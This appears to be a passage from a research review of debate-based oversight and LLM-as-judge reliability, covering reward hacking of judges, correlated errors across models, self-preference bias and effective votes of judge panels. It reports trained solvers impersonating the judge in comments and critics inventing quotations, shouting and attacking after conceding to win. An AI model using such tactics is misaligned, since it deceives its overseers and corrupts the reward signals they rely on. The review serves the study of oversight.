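*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of incorrect answers it rejects, *FP* the number of incorrect answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

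Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones. Later in training, 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 68 of them and 24 of the incorrect ones. The solver's average reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.92, while the judge's MCC has fallen from 0.61 to 0.29.

When the solver was trained without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

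In practice, this stability matters more than the two extra points. On a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy peaks, and the rising reward makes further training look worthwhile. Without a critic, a developer would get the 72.6% model only by happening to stop at the right moment. Training with a critic makes the timing less important, because accuracy drops only slightly if training runs too long.

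Slower learning might explain part of the stability. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the normal learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver would have taken longer to discover tricks. But its accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Matches between earlier and later versions of the two players suggested that both had largely stopped improving by then, so hacking had a long time to appear afterwards.

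The solver trained without a critic began to insert comments impersonating the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to impersonate the judge, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

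Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the policy learned to hack it faster than before. When the solver wrote short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic also exploited the judge, which favoured long arguments. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. In the main experiments, the critic lost some of its reward if it exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the solver's accuracy was similar with all three limits.

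Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward.

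Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But a 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. They chose mathematics because they could check the answers, but debate is meant for tasks such as judging whether code is easy to maintain. In those tasks, an empty objection may be harder to recognise, and no one could choose a word limit by measuring accuracy.

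A critic may also be able to identify correct solutions but fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well. When its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

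### Weaker judges and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, to make it rely more on the debate. In some runs, the solver could also reply to the critique before the judge voted. The judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy were both highest with the critique and the reply, lower with only the critique, and lowest without a critic. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and only a critique. The reply had brought no advantage with the normal judge.

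The weakened judge became more reliable even though the debates were often dishonest. When the solver did not reply, the critic easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. In the longer debates, the solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

In another test, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a harmful habit learned in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction.

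They also write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested whether the difference in ability matters or only the quality of the judge. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the policy fooled the judge less thoroughly when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69). In two planned comparisons, the policy fooled the judge sooner in the pairing where the judge had the larger advantage over it, whereas a larger advantage should have delayed this if the difference in ability mattered most. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. The judge was smaller than the policy in only one pairing, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

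### Rising accuracy with a misled judge

Another team trained a solver and a critic at about the same time, with less reassuring results. The model being trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. Debate training raised the solver's accuracy more than training with the judge alone, but less than training with the true answers as the reward. The judge also rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer respond.

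A solver can improve under such a judge because training compares its attempts with each other. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one. Training therefore continues to favour correct solutions until the critic's attacks remove that difference.

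Kenton and colleagues think these results differ from their own partly because of how difficult the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's output to 768 tokens, which made it worse at the start. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within the limit. The problems in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment were hard enough that the policy had room to improve at both solving and criticising without such a limit.

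The rules for the critic may matter just as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows several times as many words as Kenton and colleagues gave their critic. Their critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. Both experiments indicate that a critic trained to win will exploit a weak judge if it can. Their results differ on how much this harms the solver, but the published Qwen results come from a single random seed.

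### Choosing the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated them by sampling in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave every combination a score. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. The probability of ending up with the solution ranked *k* out of 50, where 50 is the judge's favourite, is

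*P*(*k*) = (*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ

The judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, therefore simulates stronger training. For the critic, the same calculation gives more weight to the critiques that most lower the judge's score.

The 28 questions in the main tests were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, stronger selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points, but it made programming solutions more convincing to the judge and less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming and Lean. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean, where giving the solver more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

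Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped considerably. This suggests that an untrained critic may provide most of the benefit and that the contest between the two sides adds little.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary experiments, in which critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. This may be because real training lets a solver discover a trick on one problem, such as impersonating the judge, and use it on all the others, while a fixed critic never learns to respond. Sampling cannot reproduce this because each question starts afresh. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit, and the tests also had Claude's extended reasoning turned off. With so few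 questions, the calculation could have missed a modest benefit.

One published example also shows how a critic can win against a wrong solution with a bad argument. The program had to calculate how many random moves it takes on average to visit every point of a network. For a starting point connected to two others, the program's formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. A weak critique put the answer at 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. A strong one put it at 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after the weak critique and 0% after the strong one, so a wrong calculation led it to the right verdict.

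### Training the prover and the estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator protocol. The claims were about long texts, and a stronger model replaced the human judge. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and they did not become more truthful.

Guan and Hou argue that model size is not the only cause, because training may not find the strategy that is best in theory. Their experiment is too small to establish this. Both players started from a 1-billion-parameter model that had to analyse passages of several thousand words, and the prover's weights changed only once every five rounds, over at most 100 rounds. A model this small might fail to divide a claim sensibly however it was rewarded. But the protocol's guarantee does assume players that find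 a nearly optimal strategy, and none of these experiments shows that training can produce them.

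## Whether different models make different mistakes

When one model checks another, it can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and a checker accepts 20% of false claims in general. The checker will accept about 20 of them if its errors are independent of the first model's, but it might accept 80 if the two models share most of their misconceptions, and its replies would not reveal the problem. Votes, critics and judged debates all have this weakness. Experimenters often try to avoid it by using models from different companies, and since 2025 several groups have measured how much that helps.

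### Measuring how alike two models are

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure that removes this effect, called error consistency. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Error consistency compares the real figure with this expected one:

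*k* = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the results of these two models match on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would give, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts them as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice. For questions with *m* options, the agreement expected by chance is

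*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer. With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.6 and four options, this is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41. If the models' real agreement is 0.65, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.4.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers calculated similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

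Accuracy explains part of the correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score the judge gives it, because better models also tend to resemble a good judge more. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend appeared on both sets of questions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. If the trend continues, models' mistakes will become more alike as people rely more on models to check each other.

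### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which used four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

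Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured rate of agreement on wrong answers, because models that give the right answer will agree with each other and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much various features of a pair of models add to this agreement. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last row combines their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

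| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, and accuracy mattered much more than whether the models shared a developer. Wrong answer keys may exaggerate the effect of accuracy, since they account for a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, but Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly known connection, yet they chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

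Shared errors distort the scores a judge gives. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. Both get the other 20 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of these, the judge marks those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model that answers 90 correctly, including the judge's 80, loses credit for the ten that the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

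### Judges and their own writing

A judge may also favour an answer because it wrote the answer itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked this preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. This bias is hard to separate from good judgement, because a strong model's answers may be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed that same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, with average gaps ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6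 Sol.

A simple count of wins would have suggested a much larger difference in bias between Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also rated them highly, so it placed them only 0.97 positions higher than the rest of the panel did. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.73 positions higher than the rest of the panel did.

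Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias on the 200 questions where this was tested. It averaged 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. The models may be responding to a familiar style or to their own idea of a good answer. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment can't show whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that rewriting answers to disguise their style makes judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers, but judges can still tell answers apart by the opinions in them. Removing the preference completely would require judges to ignore their own beliefs about what is correct.

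Other experiments suggest that judges' bias toward their own answers is smaller or less consistent than early results implied. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. The preference was harmful mostly on questions that the judge itself had answered incorrectly.

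A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be showing a preference for its own text, because a judge that can't solve a question may be choosing almost at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether its preference weakened. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. When *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured their own, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no preference.

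Models may also share preferences. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Across products, films and research papers, the models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the question. If newer models also share this preference, replacing one judge with another would not remove it.

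### Nine judges and two effective votes

Condorcet's argument for majority voting assumes independent errors, and correlated errors make a panel worth fewer votes than it has members. Suppose each of *k* judges has errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of every pair have correlation *φ*. The variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) / *k*, whereas *n* independent judges would have a variance of *σ*² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

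*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

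9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes

More judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently of one another. The table compares the real panel with the simulated one, in per cent. SNLI is a second set of sentence pairs, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot replies is better.

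| Task | Best single judge | Panel's majority vote | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The panel fell 22 points short of independent voting on the main test and about 7 to 14 points short on the others. Kohli tried two other ways of combining the votes, one that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes and one that gives more weight to judges with a better record. Neither recovered more than 11% of any shortfall. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

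Weighting can't help when every judge makes the same mistake. In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

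The main test may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the errors were false verdicts of "contradiction", so the models may have understood the instructions differently from the human labellers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and lists unstated labelling conventions as one possible cause. But Kohli's panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. By the same formula, ten human labellers had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task.

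The average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the first two err independently. If the third is wrong whenever exactly one of the others is wrong, the three are never all wrong at once. If it is wrong whenever the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong 25% of the time. In both cases, the correlation between every pair of models is zero.

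A vote can't choose an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. No method that selects one of the models' answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on these 330 problems, although a discussion that produced a new answer could.

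### Accepting the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest form of checking, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. False agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If the errors are independent, both models accept a false claim with probability *p*₁*p*₂. In general, the covariance of the two errors is the probability that both occur minus *p*₁*p*₂. It also equals the correlation *ρ* times the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Therefore

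false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims. With independent errors, false agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, it is

0.005 + 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.0475) = 0.005 + 0.0196 ≈ 2.5%

which is five times as high, although neither model has become less accurate. The second model would then expose only about half of the better model's errors by disagreeing, instead of 90%. False agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, here 5%.

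Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and people often need a check because they don't know. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and a researcher can count it without knowing which claim is false.

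The share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one is a lower bound on false agreement. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the lower bound is 6%.

The bound misses consistent errors. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", neither contradicts itself, and their answers look just like those of two models that are right. Cross-examination fails on consistent errors for the same reason. A model that has learned never to contradict itself could have a lower bound near zero and still make many mistakes.

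Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. After they corrected for a tendency to answer "yes", the bound captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement between models, depending on the type of claim. On three of the sets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the bound could certify only 2% to 11%.

Using simple classifiers called probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their answers, reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, so the improvement came from greater accuracy.

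### What a different model family adds

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on average, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit was so small. Roughly half of false agreement came from the product *p*₁*p*₂, which does not depend on the correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and have a correlation of 0.36, their false agreement is 4.0% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, gives 4.0% + 4.2% = 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the result is 5.0% + 4.5% = 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. A replacement from the original family that accepts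 only 15% would give 8.1%.

False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a much wider spread than the difference between the averages for pairs within and across families. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a checker by measuring, on similar material, how accurate it is and how often it shares the other model's errors. Their experiment used fixed claims and immediate yes-or-no answers, so shared errors could be more or less common when one model reasons about another's work.

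Other results also show that model family doesn't reliably predict which models make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found an error consistency of 0.78 between a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge, but only 0.52 between two Qwen judges of different sizes. The Qwen and Gemma judges gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

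Some checkers make quite different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check research reports and programming work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the programming. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in programming tasks as compulsory. These percentages include overlap that would occur by chance, so they are not directly comparable with correlations.

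The clearest case for mixed panels is *SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026). Models checked 12,726 product descriptions in four languages, deciding whether the text supported a stated detail, contradicted it or did neither. Combining seven model families with three different prompts produced 21 judges. Their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

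Using different model families helped more than using different prompts. Three judges from different families with the same prompt averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family with different prompts. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. It averaged 0.36 over all pairs, so the 21 judges provided only about 2.6 effective votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)). A panel can still beat all of its members even when it has few effective votes.

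The size of the panel's lead is uncertain because Scarinci and colleagues used the panel's own votes to help set the correct labels. A program had generated each description to fit an intended label. If the panel's vote matched that label, the researchers accepted it without human review, which happened for 89% of the descriptions. In all of these cases, the panel was scored as right and any judge that disagreed with it was scored as wrong. An expert checked 400 of them and rejected 12, so the researchers estimate that about 2% of all descriptions have a wrong label of this kind. If the best single judge was right on about three quarters of those, the panel's lead would disappear.

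A panel of judges can be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires correct labels. Amazon's panel scored about seven points higher than its average member. Kohli's main panel scored between four and five points higher than its average member, though it hardly improved on its best one.
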